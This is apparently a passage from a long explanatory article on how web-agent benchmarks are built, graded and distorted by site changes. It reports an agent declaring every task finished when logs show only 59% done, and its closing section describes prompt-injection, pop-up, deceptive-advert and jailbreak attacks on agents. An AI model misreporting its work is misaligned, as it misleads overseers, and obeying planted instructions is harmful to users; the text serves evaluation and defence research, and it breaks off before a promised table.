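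WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are sentences with blanks for details such as names. An agent that misunderstands one template may fail three or four tasks, so the benchmark has fewer than 812 independent tests.

Hosting the sites also lets researchers test agents on private accounts. In the shop, the agent starts out logged in as a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, so one task can be to find out when the customer last bought shampoo. Another task is to delete a scammer's reviews, which researchers could not responsibly try on Amazon.

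Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that contains its software and data. After an agent posts or deletes something, the tester discards the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Every agent therefore sees the same prices, menus and products, wherever and whenever the test runs. None of the sites shows a CAPTCHA.

In 2023 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.4% of WebArena's tasks, while computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample. The top score on Steel.dev's list is now 74.3%, from February 2026. Because researchers host WebArena's sites, no part of this rise can come from easier pages or fewer blocked visits, as it could on a live-web benchmark, but different harnesses and graders may have contributed.

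### The best product under $20

Even when a site doesn't change, a benchmark's stored answers can be wrong. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined how high an agent could score on WebArena. They excluded the map tasks, leaving 684, and reviewed the 229 that three different agents had all failed. The benchmark was at fault in 134 of these, with 75 annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, and 59 grading problems. Some graders, for example, required an exact match although the agent hadn't been told to return only the answer, so a correct reply failed if it contained extra words.

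One faulty task is to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and failed. The stored answer is that the task is impossible, because the shop can't sort by rating and the category has too many products.

The 134 faulty tasks make up about 20% of the 684, so even a perfect agent would score only about 80%. The true share is probably higher, because Miyai and colleagues didn't review tasks that at least one agent had passed, and some of those passes may have been mistakes. If the maximum score is similar for the full list, the top score of 74.3% leaves room to improve by about 6 points instead of 26.

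WebArena also includes some tasks that are impossible by design, for which the correct reply is "N/A". The published success rates imply that there are 36. An agent that replied "N/A" to every task without opening a page would score 4.4%, close to the 5.05% scored by the weakest model in the original paper, Google's text-bison-001.

### Auditing all 812 tasks

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original sites but aims to measure agents' performance more accurately. The team audited all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and repaired graders that didn't match their tasks. For one baseline agent, this reduced false negatives (successful runs marked as failures) by about 11%. The 20% from Miyai and colleagues counts faulty tasks rather than wrongly graded runs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

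The original graders also passed some runs that should have failed. The documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the released version of the benchmark, describes a data-retrieval task as an example. An agent that misunderstood the task and only opened the right page could pass, because the original grader checked only which page the agent had reached.

In the new version, the agent returns a structured reply that gives the type of operation (retrieving, changing or navigating), whether it succeeded, and any data it found. A program grades the result without using a language model. It puts the data into a standard form, so that "Jan" and "January" match, and compares it with the reference. To check changes and navigation, it reads a log of the requests that the browser sent to the site.

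The log also lets anyone regrade an old run without starting the websites. The evidence is stored with the run, so regrading it with the same program should always give the same result, unlike Huang and colleagues' regrading against live pages.

Correcting a frozen benchmark is also more worthwhile than correcting a live one, because a corrected reference answer stays correct as long as the site's data doesn't change.

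But the corrections create new versions. The paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* (2026) lists 258, so a score on the Hard subset means little without the number of tasks. ServiceNow gives every task a revision number and stores a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for the tasks and the grader. If researchers publish these, readers can tell exactly which version produced a result.

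### A forum post that the grader missed

The new grader can still fail an agent that completed the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) introduces Baya, an agent that can use a site's API, an interface for programs, instead of its pages. Baya can create the forum post that a task requires without sending the browser request that the grader checks for, so the run fails even though the post exists. For such tasks, the researchers therefore combined WebArena Verified's corrected instructions with the original checks of the site's state.

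For agents that use only a browser, checking the request log is probably more reliable than checking one page element. But the result then depends partly on the route the agent takes, a problem that WebArena's page-state checks avoided.

Other teams have changed the grading too. *Surfer 2* (2025) used a majority vote among five copies of GPT-4.1 wherever a language model assessed an answer, while the original grading used a single GPT-4. The Surfer 2 team also gave its agent extra instructions for each category of site. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human reviewers checked every failed run on a smaller version of the benchmark and changed the verdict if they found clear evidence of success.

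The WebArena-Lite audit can only raise a score, like Browser Use's review of its WebVoyager failures, because runs that the grader wrongly passed still count as successes. The audit reduces the harm by publishing the original score next to the corrected one.

### The map stops finding places

Hosting a website lets researchers keep its design fixed, but the software and files it depends on can still fail. According to Miyai and colleagues, WebArena's map has had problems since April 2025, and searches for places no longer return results. Map tasks make up 128 of WebArena's 812 tasks, or 16%, so a team that runs the full benchmark with a broken map could lose up to 16 percentage points for reasons unrelated to its agent.

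Even when the map worked, a search for "CMU" gave a slightly different location from "Carnegie Mellon University", and results could depend on which part of the map was on screen. So an agent can be penalised for a trivial choice of words even when the site responds the same way to the same actions.

Downloads can disappear as well. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results for only 789 of the WebArena Verified tasks, because the team couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 needed. The site copies are also large, with the original GitLab one taking up more than 100 GB. In February 2026 ServiceNow released images up to 92% smaller, with fixes for several known problems and a new test version of the map. The new images make the benchmark easier to run, but because of them an agent tested in 2026 may be using slightly different sites from one tested in 2023.

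A private server can keep out the agents that researchers want to test. When Miyai and colleagues tried to run OpenAI's Operator on the WebArena sites, it couldn't establish a secure connection and they had to give up. This affects the leaderboard much as a CAPTCHA does.

### Samantha Jones

Models may have learned WebArena's answers in training, as with AssistantBench's lasting answers. One WebArena task is to name the customer with the most cancelled orders. The original paper, online since 2023, gives the answer, Samantha Jones, as an example. A model trained on the paper could pass without visiting the shop, and resetting the site would not prevent this.

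Agents can also answer from general knowledge instead of browsing. Miyai and colleagues describe a map task that asks for all international airports within 30 km of the Carnegie Art Museum. The map's search is too limited to answer this easily, so agents passed by listing airports they already knew. Nobody knows how much memorisation contributes to current WebArena scores. Measuring it would require new tasks on the same sites, with unpublished answers.

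Developers can adapt their agents to frozen sites too. OpenAI wrote tips for each WebArena site, and Miyai and colleagues reused them. According to one tip, an order marked "processing" counts as out for delivery. The tip is reasonable because the task is unclear, but it applies only to WebArena's shop. On real websites, an agent would have to work out such rules itself.

### A recorded page that still responds

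Building a whole online shop is a lot of work just to test whether an agent can use a calendar. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead records real pages and replays them in a browser. The recordings use the Web ARChive format, which stores a page's code and images along with the responses the site's server sent during the recording. The agent can click and type on the replayed page, and every attempt starts from a fresh copy.

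WARC-Bench has 438 tasks, 238 for development and 200 for the final test. Each is a subtask, a short piece of a longer job that a person can finish in 1 to 20 actions. Examples include choosing a start date, setting a slider and entering text in a spreadsheet cell. The final test uses only real pages, while most development tasks use pages written by a language model.

Mind2Web compares the agent's steps with a human's, while WARC-Bench uses a short program to check the result, such as whether a slider is set to 4. For questions about a page, the program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. An agent can therefore pass even if it uses the keyboard where the researcher used the mouse, or makes a mistake and corrects it.

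Replay works well for subtasks because much of what they need is already in the page. When someone opens a calendar, the page's own code usually draws the next month without contacting the website. The archive contains that code, so the replayed page can respond to choices that nobody made during the recording.

A search is different because the page gets its results from a server, and the archive has only the responses to queries that the researcher entered while recording. If the researcher searched for "laptop" and the agent types "notebook", the archive has no response to replay and the agent gets an error.

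The number of missing responses grows quickly in longer tasks. A shop with ten on/off filters has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, filter combinations. If each combination needs its own response from the server, a researcher would have to record all 1,024 for every search term to let an agent explore freely. Srivastava and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the tasks short.

Srivastava and colleagues also say that sites that block automated visitors, including those protected by Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, often can't be recorded. Such sites therefore make up a smaller share of WARC-Bench than of the web as a whole.

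The best model in the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 64.8% of the final tasks. Srivastava and colleagues argue that real pages are harder than generated ones, and most models did score lower on real pages in the development set. OpenAI's computer-use model fell from 62.2% on generated pages to 49.4% on real ones, but Claude fell only from 84.3% to 81.7%. Claude's scores on the development and final sets of real-page tasks differed by 17 points, so the choice of tasks affected its score more than whether the pages were real.

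### Rebuilding 153 websites

A third approach is to rebuild well-known websites so that agents can use the copies much as they would the originals. REAL, a 2025 benchmark by Garg and colleagues, has copies of 11 real websites that respond predictably and save an agent's changes, though the agent starts already logged in. WebHarbor, from November 2026, has 153 sites and requires agents to log in.

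WebHarbor covers the websites from WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, whose outdated and blocked tasks led its creators to build copies. Nobody could copy all of Amazon, so they rebuild only what the tasks need, in five steps:

1. **Define the tasks.** Each task specifies its first and last pages, the information that must be there, the actions the agent has to take and any changes that must persist. The team reused WebVoyager's tasks. For the other sites, people chose the main functions, a language model proposed tasks and people revised them.
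2. **Build the site.** A coding agent explores the real website in a browser and notes its layout, links and controls. It then writes a working copy with its own database and images.
3. **Try every task.** The coding agent attempts each task on the copy until it reaches something that doesn't work. It adds the missing page, data or form, resets the site and tries again.
4. **Remove shortcuts.** The coding agent looks for places where the site gives the answer away, such as a search with only one result. It adds at least five products or other items that almost fit each task but fail one requirement.
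5. **Review and reset.** People compare the copy with the original and carry out every task themselves. They send defects back to the coding agent until they approve the site. To reset it, the software restores a saved database file.

The project took 57 contributors about five months and produced 3,518 tasks. Each of the 153 sites went through two or three rounds of human review, at one to two hours per round, for a total of roughly 300 to 900 hours of review. A reset takes about 6 seconds, so researchers can run thousands of attempts, which matters for training as well as testing.

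About a third of the tasks require a login, and 36% make a lasting change, such as a booking. Live-web benchmarks include few tasks like these, because researchers would need real accounts and might have to pay for hotel rooms.

### What the coding agents missed

A pilot with 26 sites showed why human review was necessary. Thirteen sites had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match the product descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing.

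These defects are a new source of error. A dead button on a live site would also affect real users, but one on a copy may exist only because a coding agent left it unfinished. Human reviewers can find such buttons along the routes that the tasks require but are less likely to notice them elsewhere, so an agent that tries an unusual but sensible route could reach an unfinished part of the site.

Some features are also hard to copy. WebHarbor replaces interactive maps and constantly changing information, such as live prices, with approximations or fixed images. Its sites average 37 pages each, far more than the earlier generated sites in its comparison but only a tiny fraction of the number in a real shop.

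Grading is also still difficult, even on frozen sites. In WebHarbor's 306-task test set, a program checked the answers and the changes to each site, and a separate AI agent judged the same runs. The paper's text reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exceeds 95% under both measures, but its results table gives 95.4% for the AI judge and 86.7% for the program, a gap of nearly nine points.

For most agents, the two graders agreed on about 87% to 99% of runs, which WebHarbor presents as evidence that the test set is reliable. But the team had kept only tasks on which a program and an AI judge mostly agreed, so agreement would probably be lower on an unselected set of tasks.

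### The same models on real websites

An agent might do well in any of these sandboxes and badly on the real web. Miyai and colleagues tested this with WebChoreArena, a set of 532 tedious tasks on WebArena's sites, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. They wrote another 70 such tasks for real websites and gave them to three models. WebHarbor similarly compares its copies of WebVoyager's 15 sites with the live benchmark.

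| Comparison | Model | Hosted sites | Real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebChoreArena | GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| WebHarbor | Orchard-4B | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 74.7% | 55.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.8% | 52.6% |

In both comparisons, the models' ranking stayed the same. Six of the seven scored lower on the real web. The exception, GPT-4o, solved only 4 of the 70 real tasks, so its apparent improvement could easily be luck.

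The matching order is encouraging but weak evidence. On the real sites, GPT-5 solved 22 of the 70 tasks and Gemini solved 17, a difference that could be due to chance. A random ordering of WebHarbor's four models would match one time in 24. Both comparisons also involve models of very different strength, which are the easiest to rank.

The gaps between models' scores are less consistent. Orchard-4B beat GPT-5.1 by 18 points on the real sites but by only 4 on the copies. A developer who tested both on WebHarbor might reasonably consider them equally good and choose the cheaper one, then find a large difference in practice.

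Researchers also can't use a fixed ratio to convert scores on hosted sites into scores on real ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both kept about two thirds of their sandbox scores on real websites, but in WebHarbor's comparison the share ranged from 75% to 94%.

The reasons for the drop are uncertain. Miyai and colleagues report that many real sites blocked their agents and that changing content made answers hard to verify. They also used different, possibly harder, tasks on the real sites. WebHarbor attributes its higher scores to hosting sites that don't change or block agents, but its simpler pages could also have raised the scores. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the same tasks on a copy and on the original in the same week, and count blocked runs separately.

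Researchers have isolated the effect of one difference between sandboxes and ordinary use, automatic login. WebArena normally logs the agent in, but the WebHarbor team turned this off for 226 tasks and put the username and password in the instructions. Four small agents scored 1.8 to 4.9 points lower. Login therefore explains a little of the gap, at least for sites that require only a password and not a code sent to a phone.

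### Why one team gave up on live sites

*ScaleCUA* (2025), a paper on training agents to operate computers, "deliberately abandoned" tests on real websites. It argues that even well-maintained live-web benchmarks become unfair because each update gives later agents a different test. It preferred WebArena and similar benchmarks because their sites are stable and researchers can access the sites' internal data, which makes it easier to write new tasks and graders.

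The argument about access to data is strong, since a program that can read a shop's database can confirm an order without relying on a judge. The argument about updates is weaker than it looks, because WebArena has also had to revise its tasks, graders and software, so its users have to keep track of versions too. But they can download an old version and run it again, which they couldn't do with a live site like Amazon.

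*CAP* (2026) instead tests agents on the live web with a benchmark of 420 tasks, and its creators accept that scores will drift as websites change. They try to annotate and test each task within about a week, avoid information that changes quickly and advise researchers to report the date of every score. They also keep 228 tasks private to make memorisation harder, a precaution that sandboxes with public answers need just as much.

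Zhu and colleagues argue that controlled and live tests measure different things, so neither can replace the other. They compare a controlled test to a wind tunnel, where engineers can find out which of two wings performs better in the same airflow, but the result doesn't guarantee how either will perform in untested conditions. Similarly, if two models use the same harness on the same WebArena sites, the difference in their scores is good evidence of how the models compare, but much weaker evidence of whether a customer could rely on either of them to book a flight.

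A live test can show how often a finished product worked on certain sites during a certain week. But when the agent fails, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the model made a mistake or the website behaved unusually. Zhu and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't combine results from live and controlled tests in a single ranking. They add that a controlled test can still have problems with bad graders and memorised answers, as WebArena did.

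Researchers can also add disruptions to a sandbox. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues placed a tool between agents and websites to simulate common failures, including on WebArena and REAL, and success rates fell significantly. Stable sandboxes therefore leave out a kind of difficulty that agents handle badly, but researchers can add it back in a repeatable form. *TimeWarp* takes another approach and hosts several versions of the same website.

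## TimeWarp, which changes websites on purpose

A live website's layout, content and access rules may all change between tests, and any of these changes could affect an agent's score. *TimeWarp*, a self-hosted benchmark from March 2026 that has since been revised, changes only the interface. One screenshot-based agent completed 2.6% of the tasks on one version of the sites and 21.4% on another, even though the correct answers were the same.

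### From Wikipedia in 2001 to Temu in 2025

WebArena, WARC-Bench and WebHarbor reproduce websites roughly as they are now, while TimeWarp has six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. The content comes from Simple English Wikipedia, Wikinews and about 1.18 million Amazon products. Versions 1 to 5 imitate real designs in chronological order, from Wikipedia, BBC News and Amazon around 2000 to Wikipedia, BBC News and Temu in 2025. Version 6 is a plain interface for comparison.

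The versions differ in how they work as well as how they look. In the oldest encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page, a search must match an article's title exactly, and long articles have no table of contents. On the newest news site, the agent has to click an icon before it can type a search. The 2025 shop interrupts visitors with pop-up advertisements.

The benchmark has 231 goals, such as finding out whether a certain microphone works with the Wii games console. Each goal applies to all six versions, for a total of 1,386 tasks. The data and the correct answers are the same in every version, so any difference between an agent's scores on two versions comes from the interface or from chance. Programs grade the results for 229 of the goals, and a language model grades the other two.

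The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has real pages from the same years, but the researchers decided against testing agents on it. An agent gets an error if it follows a link to a page that wasn't saved, and the archive limits how many requests a visitor can make.

### Reading the code or looking at the page

The researchers set aside 128 goals for training and used the other 103 for testing. They ran each test three times, so every agent score below is based on 309 attempts. The text-based agents read either the page's HTML or an outline of its elements. The vision-based agents see screenshots with numbered boxes around the links and buttons, as WebVoyager's agent does.

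| Model and input | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, text outline | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking, HTML | 28.8% | 28.8% | 29.5% | 32.0% | 26.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, screenshots | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
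| Gemma-3 12B, screenshots | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

Qwen-3 VL 8B appears twice because it can read both HTML and screenshots. On version 1 it completed 27.8% of the tasks from HTML and 2.6% from screenshots, so it understood many of the tasks but couldn't navigate the page from screenshots. Several vision-based agents never found the search box at the bottom of the oldest encyclopedia and clicked on things that weren't links or buttons.

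The scores of the text-based agents vary by 5 to 7 points across the six versions. With 309 attempts per version, chance alone could produce a gap of about that size between the best and worst scores, so this is weak evidence that the interface affected these agents. The 19-point range for Qwen-3 VL with screenshots is far too large to be chance.

The ranking of the two vision-based agents also changes. Gemma scores higher on versions 1 to 3, and Qwen on versions 4 to 6. Even a fair side-by-side test therefore shows only which agent is better on the current interface, and a redesign could reverse the result.

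People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version. The scores are equal partly because participants tried each task on one randomly chosen version, then repeated only some of the tasks on all six. But the repeated tasks included every one they had failed, so the old designs probably didn't make many tasks impossible.

These agents all use small open models because the researchers also wanted to train them. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 149 tasks across ten generated websites. They changed text sizes, rotated some elements and moved others. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 55.0% of the checkpoints within tasks on the normal sites and 41.6% on the distorted ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 55.5% to 49.1%, so two models that had scored almost the same were now more than seven points apart. The other six models also did worse. Few real redesigns rotate buttons, so these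 figures are better evidence that layout affects large models than of how much an ordinary redesign would affect them.

### Learning one version too well

Developers often improve a small model by training it to imitate a stronger agent. In TimeWarp, the researchers trained Qwen-3 4B on recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5 working on different versions of the websites, then tested the small model on all six versions.

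| Versions in the training data | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no extra training) | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

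Training on version 1 raised the model's score by one point on that version and lowered it by nine on version 5. A model that imitates recordings of one interface may repeat steps, such as typing straight into a search box, on interfaces where they no longer work. This makes it more plausible that website changes contributed to the poor live results of MindAct, the Mind2Web agent whose training pages were a year old.

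The model trained on versions 1 to 5 did about as well on version 6 as on the versions it was trained on. But it was also trained on about five times as many recordings as the single-version models, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from using several versions.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for variety. Suppose the training data covers k versions, with M recorded steps from each. With high probability, the model's average error on a new version exceeds its training error by at most

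c/√(kM) + c/√k

where c depends on the number of possible models and the level of confidence required. More recordings of the same versions reduce only the first term, while more versions reduce both. The proof assumes that versions are independent random draws, which successive redesigns of one site are not. The value of c is also enormous for a real language model, so the formula supports adding versions but can't predict a score.

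The best-known results come from training on all six versions, which raised the average score of Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7% and of Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%. The variety of interfaces can account for only part of this gain. When Qwen-3 4B imitated only the actions in the recordings from all six versions, its score fell to 18.5%. Adding GPT-5's written reasoning raised it to 27.4%, and adding GPT-5's plans and notes raised it to 37.7%.

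These agents had also trained on every interface in the test. When version 6 was an interface the agent hadn't seen, the improvement there was smaller, from 23.0% to 29.7%. After the full training, the average score of the thinking variant of Qwen-3 4B fell slightly, from 28.8% to 27.4%.

The method for collecting the recordings could help developers whose agents work on changing sites. A language model drafts a plan for each goal, a person corrects it using one version of the site, and GPT-5 then follows the plan on all six versions. GPT-5 completed 757 of the 768 training tasks this way. A person took 27 seconds on average to correct a plan, compared with almost two minutes to record a task by hand. After a redesign, developers can run the same plans again to get new recordings.

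### Seventeen years in one version

The differences between TimeWarp's versions are much larger than most changes to a live website. Version 4 of its encyclopedia, for example, represents Wikipedia from 2005 to 2022. People use a typical live-web benchmark for one or two years, and most of its sites would stay within a single TimeWarp version for that long. Their owners might still move some buttons, rename a menu and add a cookie notice, but TimeWarp doesn't measure the effect of such small, continual edits. Its 19-point range shows that interface changes can matter a great deal, but it isn't an estimate of the effect of a year's changes.

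Because its content is fixed, TimeWarp also has no price changes or stale reference answers. Its sites don't block bots, and none is a real commercial site with accounts, payments and pages that vary by region. The researchers would like to add social media, office software, streaming services and government portals. Each new site takes about six times as much work to build as it would for an ordinary benchmark.

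The researchers used coding agents to help reconstruct the old designs and compared the results with archived pages. They couldn't find individual articles from the 2001 Wikipedia, so they extended the design of its home page to the rest of the site. Some details may therefore be wrong, but this matters little for a test of whether agents can handle an unfamiliar interface.

### Changing one control at a time

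*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes much smaller changes. The benchmark, released in September 2026, has six Russian-language mock sites and 152 tasks. Of the tasks, 65 are originals and 87 are variants, nearly all of which change a single control or the colour theme. On the hotel site, for example, an agent may have to pick a date from a pop-up calendar in one variant and type it in another. Each site logs events such as choosing a city or adding a product to the basket, and a program checks the log for the events the task requires.

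The design could show how much difference a new calendar makes, but the published scores don't separate the originals from the variants. The main result is about grading. With one harness, GPT-5.6 Luna declared all 152 tasks finished, but according to the logs it had finished only 59%. A benchmark that relied on the agent's reports would have overstated its success rate by 41 percentage points.

WebPageBench also automatically repairs tasks that contain dates. Before each run, it moves all of a task's dates forward by the same number of days so that none is in the past, and it rewrites the instructions to match. A five-night hotel stay remains five nights. This prevents one kind of expiry, as the relative dates in Emergence WebVoyager do.

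Some agents save procedures that worked, such as the steps for creating a project, and reuse them later. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, October 2026) tests whether these procedures still help after a site changes. It has 355 tasks on self-hosted copies of GitLab, the shop software Magento and the publishing system WordPress. The agent ASI learned procedures on one version of each site. It completed 53.7% of the tasks on that version and 41.8% on another version or theme of the same site. When the researchers also added pop-ups that blocked the page, it completed 15.8%.

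ASI's saved procedures can explain only part of this fall. ASI used them about 0.18 times per task on the original sites and 0.10 times on the changed ones, so it did most tasks without any. The changed sites may also have been harder to use.

WAREX tests a more temporary kind of change by disrupting the traffic between an agent and a website. Kara and colleagues used it to delay pages by ten seconds and then show a network error. The success rate of WebVoyager's agent, running on GPT-4o, fell from 42% to 2%. Telling the agent to refresh the page after an error raised the rate to 41%. A team that adds such an instruction to its harness could therefore gain a large advantage on days when websites are unreliable.

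### Tasks that still work but have become harder

A person who tries an expired task will notice that it no longer works. A change in difficulty is less obvious, because people can still complete the task and the stored answer is still correct even though an agent's chance of success has risen or fallen.

Removing expired tasks doesn't correct for changes in difficulty. If a live benchmark's websites changed from TimeWarp's version 1 to its version 4, the maintainers would have no expired tasks or outdated answers to remove. The score of Qwen-3 VL with screenshots would still rise from 2.6% to 21.4%. Because people did equally well on both versions, a manual check of the tasks probably wouldn't reveal the change in difficulty.

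Repairing a task doesn't correct for them either. When Mind2Web-Live's maintainers re-annotated a changed path, the grading became valid, but the new path may have been harder for an agent to find. Online-Mind2Web's maintainers try to match the number of steps, but this only partly helps because the count comes from people, and an agent may need more steps than before even if a person doesn't.

Even rerunning an old agent on the later date can give a misleading correction, because a redesign may affect two agents differently. Suppose Gemma, using screenshots, was the old agent and scored 7.4% on version 1. Qwen, the new agent, later scores 21.4% on version 4, an apparent improvement of 14 points. A second test of Gemma on version 4 gives 14.8%, so the usual calculation is:

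21.4 − 7.4 = (21.4 − 14.8) + (14.8 − 7.4) = 6.6 + 7.4

The calculation attributes 6.6 points to the better agent and 7.4 to the websites. But on version 1, Qwen scored 4.8 points lower than Gemma. The redesign helped Qwen much more than Gemma, and the calculation counts that extra help as agent progress.

Researchers can discover this in a sandbox by returning to version 1. On the live web, the earlier interface is gone, so they can't test the new agent on it. A partial remedy is to rerun several old agents, including some that read text and some that use screenshots. If their scores change by very different amounts, the effect of the redesign depends on the agent, and no single correction will make the old and new scores comparable.

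## Prompt-injection and other safety tests on live and hosted sites

Website changes usually lower an agent's score on ordinary tasks, but in tests of attacks on agents they can make an agent look safer than it is. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text or images in content an agent reads, aiming to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. A typical test plants such text on a page, gives the agent an ordinary task that leads there, and counts how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. If a redesigned menu stops the agent from reaching the page, or the site no longer shows the planted text, the attack fails and the test records that the agent resisted it.

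### 28% or 40%

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Its value depends on which attempts count. Suppose a team makes N attempts, the agent sees the planted content in E of them, and the attack succeeds in S. Then

S/N = (E/N) × (S/E)

S/N is the attack success rate over all attempts, and S/E is the success rate over attempts in which the agent saw the attack. The remaining term, E/N, is the exposure rate, which depends on the website and on how well the agent navigates it.

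In an invented example, 28 of 100 attacks succeed, a success rate of 28%. But in 30 of the attempts the agent never saw the planted text, perhaps because a cookie notice covered the page or a search returned different results. Among the 70 attempts in which it did, the success rate is 28/70, or 40%.

Suppose the team repeats the test after a site redesign, and only 35 attempts reach the text. If the agent is as easy to fool as before, 14 attacks succeed, and the success rate over all attempts falls from 28% to 14%. A developer who had added a defence between the two tests might believe that it had halved the risk.

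Better navigation, by contrast, can make an agent look less safe. Suppose a newer agent obeys 32% of the attacks it sees but reaches the planted text in 95% of attempts. Its rate over all attempts is 30.4%, slightly worse than the old agent's, even though the newer agent is harder to fool.

The rate over all attempts is closer to the risk a user faces with this agent, on these sites, this month. The rate after exposure is better evidence of how the agent responds to an attack, and site drift distorts it less. But an agent that recognises a suspicious address and refuses to open the page never sees the attack, so the rate after exposure omits this good defence. The simplest solution is to publish the numbers of attempts, exposures and successful attacks.

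To count exposures, researchers have to log what the agent received, not just the pages it opened. Text at the bottom of a long page may be in the code that a text-based agent reads, while an agent that works from screenshots sees it only after scrolling. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model provider's content filter may reject a request before the model produces anything, and that a score based only on answers may record this as the model's failure. In an attack test, the same rejection would look as if the model had resisted the attack. The filter does protect that provider's customers, but they could lose that protection if a developer ran the same model elsewhere.

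### Obeying the attacker and failing

An agent can also start to obey an attack but fail to complete it, which Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". Their 2025 benchmark, WASP, measures starting and finishing separately. It uses hosted copies of a forum and a code-hosting site, where the attacker can post as an ordinary user but can't change the site itself. Agents began to follow the planted instructions in up to 86% of attempts, but they completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%.

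An agent that resists an attack only because it lacks the skill to carry it out won't stay safe, because each improvement in its ordinary skills also helps it finish the attacker's task. Changes to a live site can also make an agent look safer than it is. If the attack requires the agent to change an account setting, and the site moves that setting to another menu, a fully deceived agent may fail to find it.

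Because WASP's sites are hosted, the planted text and the attacker's target stay where the researchers put them. A redesign therefore can't explain a low rate of completing the attacker's goal. To find out whether the low rate reflects caution or incompetence, researchers could give the agent a harmless version of that goal as an ordinary task. If the agent can't complete that either, its low attack success rate is little evidence of good judgment.

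### Six attacks on six hosted sites

Ying, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SecureWebArena*, test a wider range of attacks. They adapted six hosted sites from WebArena and its successor VisualWebArena: an encyclopedia, a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages, a classified-ads site and a code-hosting site. Two of their six attacks come from the user and four from the page:

| Source | Attack | What it does |
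|---|---|---|
| User | Direct injection | Adds a harmful instruction to an ordinary request |
| User | Jailbreak | Words a harmful request so as to get past the model's safety training |
| Page | Pop-up | Covers part of the page with a deceptive window |
| Page | Deceptive advert | Imitates one of the site's own controls |
| Page | Distraction | Adds confusing or conflicting visual elements |
| Page | Indirect injection | Places instructions in the page's text |

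The benchmark has five tasks for each attack on each site. Each jailbreak task comes in six versions, bringing the total to 330, and nine models attempted them all. The attacker in the page-level tests is more powerful than WASP's because it controls the site's content and design. A user is much more likely to meet such an attacker on a fraudulent shopping site than on a well-run forum.

Ying and colleagues score each run in three layers. GPT-4o labels whether the agent's first piece of reasoning shows an intent to comply with the attack. Human experts then check whether the agent took an unsafe action, and the site's own records show whether the attacker achieved the final goal. The last layer corresponds to the attack success rate over all attempts and is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human experts on only 85.5%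 of 200 sampled reasoning traces.

Pop-ups were the most effective attack and achieved the attacker's goal in 77% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. Indirect injection was the least effective on average, and its success rate across the six sites was no higher than 47% for any model. But on the code-hosting site it worked almost every time against many of the models. Each site had only five indirect-injection tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast suggests that the same kind of attack can be much more dangerous on one website than on another. Redesigning a live site could therefore change the attack success rate even if every agent still saw the attack.

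The layers also show where attacks fail. GPT-5 complied with 80% of the jailbreaks in its first reasoning, but the attacker got the final result in only 40%. Ying and colleagues report that agents often stop when they reach a critical step or recognise the danger partway through. That is a plausible explanation for the drop in a strong model like GPT-5. For Aguvis, a model specialised in operating screens, the rate fell from 100% to 35%, and it is harder to tell whether the agent stopped itself or was unable to finish the task.

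This uncertainty affects the paper's conclusion that the two screen-specialised models, Aguvis and UI-TARS-1.5, are the most secure. Their average attack success rates, calculated from the published table, are 28% and 31%, against 46% to 67% for the other seven. Without the two models' success rates on harmless versions of the same goals, caution and limited ability explain these lower rates equally well.

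The paper's text and table are also inconsistent in places. In the text, deceptive adverts succeeded against UI-TARS-1.5 in 80% of attempts and against Aguvis in 77%, but in the table both rates are 3% and the higher figures appear under pop-ups. The text also describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as comparatively resilient, although its average attack success rate of 65% is the highest of the five general-purpose models.

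### A small check on Amazon and Wikipedia

Ying and colleagues then tested three of the models on the real Amazon and Wikipedia. They used only the two attacks that come from the user, because they could not control the live pages. The table compares how often the attacker achieved the final goal.

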